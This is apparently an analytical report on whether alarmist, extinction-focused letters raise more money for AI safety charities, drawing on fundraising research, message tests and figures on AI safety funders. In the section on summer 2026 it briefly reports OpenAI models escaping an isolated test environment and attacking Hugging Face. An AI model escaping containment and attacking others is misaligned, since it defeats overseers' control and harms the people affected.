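An AI charity could still write a letter like NARAL's. If a legislature were about to vote on a bill to abolish safety testing, the letter could name the bill's sponsors and the date of the vote. It might well raise more money than a general letter. But it would not need to mention extinction, and anyone who objected to it would be objecting to ordinary lobbying.

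### What the research on fundraising recommends

Few studies have measured fear and donations together, so the average effect of fundraising techniques in general is a useful baseline. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2022) covers 21 systematic reviews, which together include 1,339 studies and more than two million people. Across the reviews that reported comparable figures, the average technique had an effect of *r* = 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.12). This is a correlation, where 0 means no effect, and it is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.16. If one of two randomly chosen people received the improved appeal, that person would be the more generous of the two about 55% of the time.

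Saeri and colleagues recommend four things in particular:

- **Focus on one person.** Donors give more when an appeal describes a single, identifiable person than when it describes a large group or gives statistics (*r* = 0.13).
- **Let others see the gift.** People give more when someone is watching (*r* = 0.15).
- **Describe what the donation will do.**
- **Make gifts tax-deductible, and say so.** A tax deduction worth $1 was associated with $1.44 in extra donations.

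The advice about describing what a gift will do has the least direct support. The reviews in that category mostly covered studies of whether people give more after seeing others behave generously. Saeri and colleagues note that too few studies have tested statements about a charity's cost-effectiveness for a meta-analysis. They infer the advice partly from evidence that donors prefer a single beneficiary because they feel their gift will make more of a difference.

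The largest summary of research on charitable giving, by Saeri and colleagues, does not estimate the effect of fear. They say that the reviews they found seldom examined emotional appeals directly, even though charities use them all the time. The summary's average effect of 0.08 is therefore not evidence for or against frightening letters.

One of the reviews comes close to the question. It combined 25 comparisons between appeals that stressed what a gift would gain and those that stressed the losses it would prevent. On average, the choice made no difference (*r* = −0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09). This counts against Miller and Krosnick's first explanation, at least outside politics, because a dislike of losses should make people give more to prevent them.

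A finding about need gives the critics more support. Donors gave more to problems that appeals described as severe, certain and calamitous, such as a famine, than to minor ones, such as a shortage of schoolbooks. Extinction is severe, but the institute puts its probability at 10 per cent, and unlike a famine, it has no victims whom donors can see on the news. The finding also compares different problems, while the institute's two letters describe the same one.

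The number of donors can be a misleading measure of how much money an appeal raises. When a fundraiser adds that "even a penny will help", more people give (*r* = 0.22), but each gives less (*r* = −0.23), and the total barely changes. Miller and Krosnick's main result is about how many women gave. A frightening letter could likewise attract more donors without raising much more money, or do the reverse.

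Saeri and colleagues have low confidence in all of these estimates. Many of the reviews did not check for selective publication, and many of the techniques had been tried only in laboratories or with sums under $10.

### A drop in the bucket

Alarmist framing usually makes a problem look bigger, and there is decent evidence that this can put donors off. A person who would gladly pay for one child's meal may lose interest on learning that a million other children are hungry. The meal would help the child just as much, but the gift now feels too small to matter. Psychologists call a closely related reaction pseudoinefficacy, in which thinking about the people one can't help makes it less satisfying to help those one can.

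One of the reviews that Saeri and colleagues summarise covered 41 studies and 13,259 people. When an appeal described a larger group of victims, people were less willing to give (*r* = −0.11), expected to feel less good about giving (*r* = −0.12) and, above all, thought their gift would have less impact (*r* = −0.21). The effect was weaker for calamities such as famine, so it may be weaker for extinction too.

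An experiment from the University of Central Florida addressed the same problem by making the remaining need look smaller. *Behavior and Charitable Giving* (2023), a review by the behavioural science nonprofit ideas42, reports that the economists John List and David Lucking-Reiley sent 3,000 letters asking for money for a university project. Every letter said that an earlier donor had covered part of the cost. When that part was 67% instead of 10%, total contributions were six times as high, and people were more than twice as likely to give.

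One explanation is that donors would rather finish a project than contribute a small part of a large one. ideas42 prefers the explanation that a large early gift persuades people the project is good, which probably accounts for some of the effect. In a separate experiment with 61,483 letters, people were 39% more likely to give when told that the Gates Foundation would match their gift than when the matching donor was anonymous, though the remaining need was the same. The Florida experiment can't separate the two explanations, but under either one, a charity that stresses how little anyone has done about a problem risks discouraging donors.

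A single gift to reduce AI risk is an extremely small drop in the bucket. In the earlier example, the $100 gift that saves eight lives on average pays for one ten-millionth of the $1 billion of work. The same gift may seem pointless to a donor who thinks about that fraction, and the best $100 they ever spent to a donor who thinks about the eight lives. The frightening letter, with its talk of "everyone you have ever met", draws attention to the size of the whole problem.

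AI safety charities also can't easily build an appeal around a single beneficiary. A malaria charity can print a photograph of one child, but nobody can photograph a future victim of AI. ideas42 notes that people may get less satisfaction from giving to a big, abstract cause than from giving to an individual or to work with quick, concrete results. Although its cause is abstract, an AI safety charity can still describe its work in concrete terms.

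### What to expect from a frightening letter

In the earlier example of the institute's mailing of 1,000 letters, the calm version raised $5,000. If readers respond as the Americans in the Finnish experiment did, the frightening version would raise about $5,100, and anything from $4,800 to $5,450 would be unsurprising. The $7,000 in that example would be well outside this range. The results from the students in Mainz suggest a slightly lower total, and research on large groups of victims offers a reason the total might fall if the letter dwells on how many people would die.

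These experiments are only a rough guide. Strangers spending a $2 bonus on rainforests may differ from people on an AI institute's mailing list, and a good copywriter might frighten readers much more than four pictures did. But none of the experiments found a large gain from fear alone.

An appeal that combines danger with a remedy has better prospects. The institute could write something like this:

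> In March the state senate will vote on a bill to end outside testing of AI models. Two of the largest AI companies are lobbying for it. Last year our tests found a fault that one of those companies then fixed. A gift of $100 pays for one more day of tests, and we will send the results to every senator before the vote.

This letter names opponents and a date, and gives a reason to think that a gift would help. In the Finnish experiment, the group that received both the threat and the information about the coalition gave the most. It gave 8 cents (about 7%) more than the group that received neither, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The NARAL letters, which all tried to convince readers that they could make a difference, suggest that a specific political threat might increase giving by much more than 7%, but this evidence comes from only a handful of gifts.

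If the new letter did raise more money, though, the remedy or the deadline might account for most of the increase. A deadline can increase giving even when the appeal mentions no danger. ideas42 reports an experiment with 39,931 people in which, a few weeks before the annual giving day Giving Tuesday, a charity offered to match gifts for three days only. People who received the offer gave $3.71 on average, compared with $1.34 for those who did not, and about as many of them gave on Giving Tuesday itself. The extra gifts were therefore probably new money rather than December donations made early, although the match surely helped as well as the deadline.

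To measure what the threat adds, the institute would have to send some people the same letter without it, keeping the remedy and the deadline. The result would probably depend on who receives the letter, because in the 2002 surveys threat was more strongly associated with giving among richer people and those who already cared about the issue. A frightening letter about AI would therefore probably work best on well-off people who already worry about AI, many of whom would have given in response to a calm letter.

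## How people respond to extinction messages about AI

The third premise is that frightening messages still work when the danger is human extinction from AI. Most researchers studying this have compared extinction with other AI harms, such as lost jobs. Far fewer have kept the danger the same and changed only the tone, as the institute does in its two letters.

### Extinction compared with other harms

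Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It measured their willingness to act after they had read about a harm from AI. On an index running to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score of all. A tech founder new to AI safety summarised the results, dated March 2026, in a LessWrong post titled *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

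Extinction's score of 14 doesn't necessarily mean that reading about it had almost no effect. The score's meaning depends on how the lab built the index, which the founder doesn't explain. If 0 represents people who read about no harm and 100 represents the effect of the best topic, environmental harms, then extinction had 14% of that topic's effect. In that case, if reading about the environment raised the share of people willing to act from 20% to 40%, reading about extinction raised it to 22.8%. If the environment raised it only to 22%, extinction raised it to 20.3%. If the lab instead scored topics by their rank on several questions, environmental harms could have won every question by a tiny margin, and the score wouldn't measure the size of the gap. Under either method, extinction ranks below the other topics.

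More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. The founder gives only this total, so people who read about extinction may have signed as often as anyone else. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, the lab planned eight groups for each experiment. If the trial used eight groups, about 430 people read about each harm, and a difference of less than six percentage points between the signing rates for two harms could easily be due to chance.

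Donating was probably not among the actions. The proposal gives signing a petition and joining a campaign group as examples, and the founder doesn't mention donations. But the lab changed other parts of the plan, which included an American experiment, so it may have changed the actions too.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is more direct evidence against appealing to fear. This is only a correlation, like the link between fear and gifts in the Finnish climate experiment, but it fits the NARAL threat letter, which gave readers opponents to be angry with. Someone who objects to a data centre can likewise be angry with its owner and complain at a planning meeting.

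The founder also points to behaviour outside the trial. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a march takes most of a day.

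Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found that extinction messages ranked last, this time among Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Over two days in October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four random messages, and people chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Jobs did best on average, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

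This method also produces a ranking and nothing more. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

Every question adds one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some message has to come last even if all 18 would have persuaded people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

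The people in this survey had to predict what would move them, and people are not very good at that. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them to act on climate change. When the researchers tested the messages on 350,000 social media users, urgent instructions and pictures of floods got more engagement. This supports the critics, although the study measured engagement rather than donations, and people have seen floods but not extinction caused by AI.

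Trippenbach and colleagues also favour the strategy that their test supports. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, and their paper urges campaigners to begin with jobs and children. A different result would have undermined their argument. They do take extinction risk seriously, and they hope that rules adopted for everyday harms will also reduce it.

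### Fear of death, or lack of familiarity

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages would do so badly. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they defend their worldview and dismiss the message. People also underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a warning that AI could improve itself out of control within months sounds unrealistic. And people take less interest in dangers they can't connect with their own lives.

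Trippenbach and colleagues take these ideas from research on other subjects and call the extension to AI "inferential". Their survey shows which messages people chose, but not why.

Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence doesn't fit well with their explanation that extinction messages put people off by reminding them of death. Weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old boy and its connection with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that roused the public. They explain this exception by saying that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima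 and that many had lived through the Second World War. That's a reasonable answer, but it implies that messages about extinction from AI do poorly because nobody has seen anything like it, rather than because it involves death.

In one experiment, researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of four AI risks, including deepfakes and the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics. All the stories made people more concerned about AI, but those about a single victim had a larger effect, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was invented, while the others resembled real news reports. So a charity can use an invented victim to illustrate a future disaster. It is less clear whether this would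 work for a disaster that kills everyone, and the researchers measured concern, not giving.

Another remark by Trippenbach and colleagues matters more for fundraising. They write that people who work on AI safety were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and that such people seem to be unusual. A campaign to change the law needs ordinary voters, so it is right to measure the average response of the whole public, but a charity can raise the money it needs from a few unusual people. If the institute wrote to 1,000 strangers about extinction, and 980 threw the letter away in disgust while 20 gave $500 each, it would raise $10,000. A letter about jobs that everyone found sensible and that brought in 50 gifts of $50 would raise $2,500, though it would easily win both of these message tests.

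### The same danger in two tones

An Oxford master's dissertation, described by Johanna in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, came closer to comparing the institute's two letters. The study randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or people lost control of them. One article described only the dangers, one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of the three.

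The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

The frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest with the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Fear was associated with support for regulation, but the belief that regulation would work seemed to matter more, and the hopeful article did more to encourage that belief.

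Deciding whether to give to the institute seems more like answering the regulation question than the pause question. Anyone who is afraid of AI can see the point of pausing it, but a donor has to believe that the tests will work. If that comparison is right, a convincing account of the work would help fundraising more than fear would, as Witte's model also implies.

Both the frightening and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk and to talk about it in the next six months. These intentions were the study's closest measure of willingness to make an effort, and the frightening article did not clearly increase them more than the hopeful one.

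Johanna asks readers to interpret the results cautiously because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and it was difficult to choose the statistical methods. Otto, a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which raises awareness of these dangers, noted that the study used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles could have produced the differences.

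Extinction messages do change people's opinions, despite their low rankings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which argues against leading with extinction, also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about more immediate harms. Fear appears to be part of the reason these messages change opinions, but they seem to produce less readiness to act than messages about issues closer to people's own lives.

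### What changed in the summer of 2026

All of this research except the dial tests described below came before July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Estimates of public concern before then conflict. The founder cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same foundation's surveys, say it stayed at about 60%. Presumably the surveys asked different questions.

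Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The July script argued that catastrophe was a real possibility because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which it reports had a "sizable persuasive effect". People who had seemed to take the danger as conjecture now thought it was plausible.

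Most participants had not heard of the attack before they came, so it had not made the public readier to believe in catastrophe. It had given the people who write the scripts a better example, which a charity could also use in a letter.

It is hard to say how much better, because Engagious does not report how many people took part and changed more than one thing between the rounds. Among other changes, it acknowledged in the August script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped an argument that AI was making people dumber, which the July groups had disliked. The July groups also supported all six of the proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that is typical, a campaigner who wants those policies could leave extinction out altogether, but nobody asked the participants for money.

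In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post got more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products" got 6.1 million views.

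Alarming wording can't explain much of the difference in views between Coxon's post and Mrinank Sharma's. When Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril", which is at least as frightening as Coxon's phrase, but his post drew only about 1 million views in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Polls show that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many were ready to hear that AI companies were behaving recklessly. He adds that people often repeat a claim because they see others repeating it, whether or not it is true, and that this can make agreement look far more widespread than it is.

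A jump in donations that week would not show that alarming words raise money, because the public mood could have caused it, and charities have little control over that. Lichtenberg gives no figures for donations, and the number of views isn't enough to estimate them reliably. The post raised $10,000 if one view in a million led to a $100 gift, but $1 million if one in ten thousand did.

### From opinions to gifts

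Views, concern and signatures are poor substitutes for data on donations because an appeal can increase one of them a lot and another hardly at all. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions, signatures and donations in the same experiments. The 14,779 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, talked with AI models for about seven minutes. In the main groups, the model tried to win support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the control group, it chatted about a neutral topic.

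In the first experiment, persuasion raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points and the average gift to the organisation behind it by 8 pence. The gifts came out of a bonus that the researchers had provided. For every 1,000 people, that is 128 more signatures and £80 more in gifts, or about 60 pence in gifts per extra signature. This would be a great success for a campaign seeking signatures, but might not be for one seeking donations.

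Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 versions, combining five AI models with three conversation styles, and found no sign of a link (*r* = 0.05). A second experiment with eight persuasion strategies gave a similar result (*r* = 0.18). Conversations that relied on facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign.

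With only fifteen versions, the 95% interval around the first correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link between opinions and signatures remains possible. The link between opinions and gifts, which these correlations don't measure, could be stronger or weaker. But inferring donations from a rise in concern requires evidence of a link, and this study found none, though it was well placed to do so.

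Surveys about AI contain a similar mismatch. Trippenbach and colleagues report that slightly more people worry about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), but in Social Change Lab's trial, jobs came out ahead of relationships, 58 to 38.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, each of the eight strategies, including one that appealed to emotions, raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, while their effects on opinions differed by a factor of about ten. The choice of strategy therefore mattered much less for signing than for opinions. If the same is true of letters, switching from a calm tone to a frightening one could noticeably change what readers believe about AI, as it did in the Oxford study, but barely change how much they give.

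The conversations also changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A charity's most likely donors already agree with it, but message tests on the general public mostly reach people who don't agree or have never thought about the subject.

No study found so far has measured donations to an AI safety nonprofit under different framings. Some charities may have tested framings on their own mailing lists without publishing the results. Trippenbach and colleagues write that data on donations or membership would be a stronger basis for judging whether the public has become more engaged.

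Such a test is simple to design but needs a lot of people. Suppose that 1% of people who get the calm letter donate, and that the frightening letter raises this to 1.2%, a valuable increase of a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the institute would have to send each letter to about 43,000 people. If it used a list of people more likely to give, and the share rose from 5% to 6%, it would still need about 8,200 for each letter. Those figures are for comparing only the number of gifts. A reliable comparison of the money raised would usually take even more people, because gifts vary so much in size that a single $50,000 gift could decide the result.

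## Who funds AI safety, and how much small donors could add

A few very large donors supply most of the money for AI safety. This counts against the fourth premise, that donors moved by frightening messages hold enough of the money to matter. The figures below, from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), show what the main grantmakers give as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
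|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Its main grant round |
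| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11M | Projection from the year so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | about $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projection from the year so far |
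| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate from money left in the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **about $566M** | **about $1.85B** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its share is expected to fall only because other large institutions plan to give more too. The biggest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

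### How reliable the figures are

Manifund acknowledges that many of these numbers are best guesses. The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is among the least certain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

The $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines $324.3 million from its AI fund with $85.0 million from a second fund, which Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes as a fund for cross-cutting work on global catastrophes, including pandemics. Not all of the $85.0 million should count as AI safety money, but Coefficient's public database also leaves out some AI grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security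 and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. If the table used the $351 million, Coefficient's share for 2025 would be 69%. With only the $324.3 million, it would be 67%.

Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, including $352 million in August. That total excludes biosecurity, but a Coefficient job advertisement gives around $1 billion for the two combined. These figures are commitments, some of which cover several years, such as a three-year, $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI.

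Some money appears in the table twice. In 2025 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, about 30% of what Manifund counts as its own giving that year. Coefficient also supports BlueDot, which makes grants itself. Manifund doubts that the double counting changes the overall picture, and removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons from the 2026 column would lower the total by only about 3%.

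A more important weakness of the table is that separate rows can share a donor, so the money is even more concentrated than it appears from the number of rows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round served a single funder, Jaan Tallinn, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the main round recommended. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons.

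Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and Moskovitz. That is up to a fifth of the total for all causes, which *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts at more than $1 billion. But these are not small donors either, since Coefficient seeks partners who can give more than $250,000 a year.

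### What a doubled appeal would add

Nobody seems to have added up what small donors give to AI safety. One indication is Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor and covers AI and other new technologies. Longview says the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690. That $1.5 million is less than 0.3% of the total in the table. Longview is now closing the fund.

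The Long-Term Future Fund, which also took donations from the public, granted just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds. Coefficient committed ten times as much in August 2026.

Suppose small donors give $2 million a year to one AI safety organisation, and a switch to alarming letters doubles that. The extra $2 million would add 0.35% to the $566 million. The organisation's own budget would double if those gifts were its only income, or grow by 20% if it also received $8 million from foundations.

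Doubling is also far more than the research on fear suggests. The top of the margin of error in the Finnish climate experiment was a 9% increase. On $2 million, that would be $180,000, or 0.03% of the field's money.

The table leaves out gifts that people make directly to organisations, so the field's true total is higher, and small donors' share of it may be larger than these funds suggest. If such gifts came to $20 million in 2025, an alarming campaign that raised them by 9% would bring in another $1.8 million, or 0.3% of the field's total with direct gifts included. Doubling them would add only about 3.4%.

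So the fourth premise fails for the field as a whole but can hold for a single organisation, and it matters which one a critic is writing about. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are concerned with the whole network of AI safety groups, whose income would hardly change if every small donor gave twice as much. Bouchard and David T were writing about MIRI, so totals for the field can't settle their argument.

Many of the larger organisations have little to gain from small donors. The research group FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters. Coefficient is giving Redwood Research, another technical group, more than $70 million over two years. If alarmist framing brought Redwood an extra $2 million a year from small donors, that would equal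 about 6% of what Coefficient gives it annually.

By contrast, a few dozen small donors would make a noticeable difference to a small project. In July 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai finished distributing $1 million among 33 projects, an average of about $30,000 each, after receiving 581 applications. A rejected project could raise $30,000 from 300 people who gave $100 each, and an appeal that found 30 more such donors would add $3,000, a tenth of the average grant.

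### Why AI safety has so few small donors

AI safety began among researchers and a few rich donors who paid for the early work, and only later sought a wider audience. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field to overlapping circles of transhumanists, who hope technology will overcome human limits, and rationalists, who try to reason more accurately. Among the donors, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, had made $330 million in grants by 2023.

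Those early researchers knew that AI could affect everyone but treated it mainly as a technical problem. Campos and Schiff contrast this with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented early on as social problems. People who worry about animals can eat less meat, and those who worry about the environment can recycle or protest. If safety depends on advanced computer science, most people have no similar way to help. Unlike a mass movement, a technical field also doesn't need many members, so a few large donations can fund its researchers.

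Wojick's comparison with environmental campaigners fails on this point. Many large environmental groups have members who pay every year, and the groups write to them often. If frightening letters raised small donors' gifts by 20% for both causes, an AI safety group that gets 5% of its income from small donors, as in the earlier example, would increase its income by only 1%. An environmental group that gets 60% of its income from them would gain 12%.

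AI safety groups have seldom asked small donors for money, so these donors' small share of funding today doesn't prove that they would refuse to give. But at Longview's average of about $690 per donor, the field would need about 82,000 small donors to raise a sum equal to 10% of the 2025 total. That is 38 times the number who gave to Longview's fund. It would need about 268,000 to match 10% of the 2026 total.

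Frightening messages may have moved rich people to give at the beginning, and one billionaire convinced by an alarming essay is worth more to a charity than thousands of ordinary readers. If recent alarm were having the same effect, new large donors should have appeared as AI became a household subject. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported, when it first appeared on LessWrong, that surprisingly few had. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from recent converts.

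The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, but he doesn't seem to be a recent convert, because he had co-founded the foundation behind his new fund in 2023. The lack of converts is not conclusive, because rich people can take years to set up a foundation, and nobody knows how many would have donated if the warnings had been milder.

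Much more money may be coming, though small donors would supply little of it. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Semafor that this could mean about $40 billion a year in donations to all causes. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than every funder in the table expects to give in 2026. Many of the donors would have made their fortunes building AI, so they are unlikely to rely on charities' letters to learn about it.

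### Gifts that count for more than their size

A small gift can raise more than its own amount if a large donor has promised to match it. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Palisade Research* records that in 2025 SFF recommended $10,000 for Palisade, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, plus $1,123,000 that included a matching pledge. For the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists $1,535,000 plus $500,000 that also included a matching pledge. MIRI has also run a matched fundraiser.

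If a pledge matches outside gifts dollar for dollar, a frightened reader's $100 brings the charity $200. In the earlier example, the extra $2 million would become $4 million. The field's gain depends on what the large donor would otherwise have done with the matching $2 million. If the donor would have kept it, the field gains $4 million, or 0.7% of the 2025 total. If the donor would have given it to another AI safety group, the field gains only the $2 million from small donors.

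The outside money doesn't have to come from small donors either. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders matched it. The tentative list of those funders included Moskovitz, with about $5 million, and two anonymous donors, who together offered more than $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which takes donations from the public, offered about $2 million. Lightcone Commons asks prospective funders to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round, which rules out nearly everyone who would donate in response to a fundraising letter.

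Small donors can also make an organisation less dependent on one patron, which is a better reason to think their gifts matter more than their size suggests. Campos and Schiff cite the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of what can happen to a movement that relies on a few rich people, and suggest that a broader donor base might make it more resilient. They also note that AI safety funders have close social ties to AI companies, which may make it harder for core organisations to pay for work hostile to the industry. A campaign against those companies might therefore value $100 from a small donor more than $100 from a foundation.

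Luke Muehlhauser, a Coefficient grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, was asked why good organisations still lacked money when Coefficient had so much. He answered in the comments on Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. His reasons included that these organisations want a wider range of funders, but money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's, and that his team lacks the staff to look at every group soon. In the post itself, he warned that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A few thousand dollars from the public could keep a small group going while it waits for Coefficient to consider it.

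Fundraising letters are likely to raise far less than a larger organisation would need to be independent of its main funder. An organisation that spends $10 million a year might get $9 million of it from a single foundation and $1 million from small donors. If the foundation left, the small donations would cover about five weeks of spending. Doubling them would cover another five weeks, while a 9% increase would cover about three more days.

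## Why large funders look for problems that money can reduce

A few institutions supply most of the money for AI safety. If they reward alarm, the critics could be right that it raises money, even if frightened readers don't give more. Since 2016, the largest of these institutions, Coefficient Giving, has publicly explained how it decides what to fund.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

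Coefficient calls choosing a cause the most important decision a philanthropist makes, on a home page that Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)* reproduces. Coefficient compares causes on three criteria. Importance is how much harm a problem does or could do. Neglectedness is how little money and effort other people put into it. Tractability is how much of the problem an extra unit of money or work would solve. In an early look at AI risk, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, similarly asked what a philanthropist could do about the problem and who else was working on it.

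A problem can be important and neglected and still be a terrible use of money. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and almost nobody is working on that, but no grant made this year would help.

Neglectedness matters mainly because the first donors to a field can pay for its best projects. If every doubling of a field's spending solves the same share of its problem, $10 million achieves about ten times as much in a field with annual spending of $100 million as in one with $1 billion. Alarm that attracts many new donors therefore makes the next grant less valuable.

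For a catastrophe that may never happen, a grantmaker can combine the criteria in one line:

reduction in risk = *p* × *f*,

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *f* is the share of that probability that the grant would remove. Alarm is mostly about *p*. Tractability is about *f*.

### Two applicants

Suppose the imaginary institute, which puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%, asks a foundation for $10 million and says that its tests would remove 0.2% of the risk. A rival group puts the chance at 95% and says that $10 million would let it remove 0.01%. Taking both at their word:

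- institute: 10% × 0.2% = 0.02 percentage points
- rival: 95% × 0.01% = 0.0095 percentage points

The institute offers about twice the risk reduction that its rival does, although the rival describes a far more frightening world. Across eight billion people, the institute would save 1.6 million lives on average, and the rival would save 760,000.

The rival could lose this comparison even if it planned the same work. People who think extinction is nearly certain usually think so because the problem looks very hard, and the harder it looks, the less any one project seems to achieve. One simple way to model this is to assume that $10 million of work cuts the odds of extinction by 0.2%, whatever those odds are. If the chance of extinction is 95%, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 18.962 to 1, which lowers the chance by 0.0095 points, the same amount the rival promised. The same cut lowers a 10% chance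 by 0.018 points, close to what the institute promised.

| Estimated chance of extinction | Reduction from the same $10 million of work (percentage points) |
|---|---|
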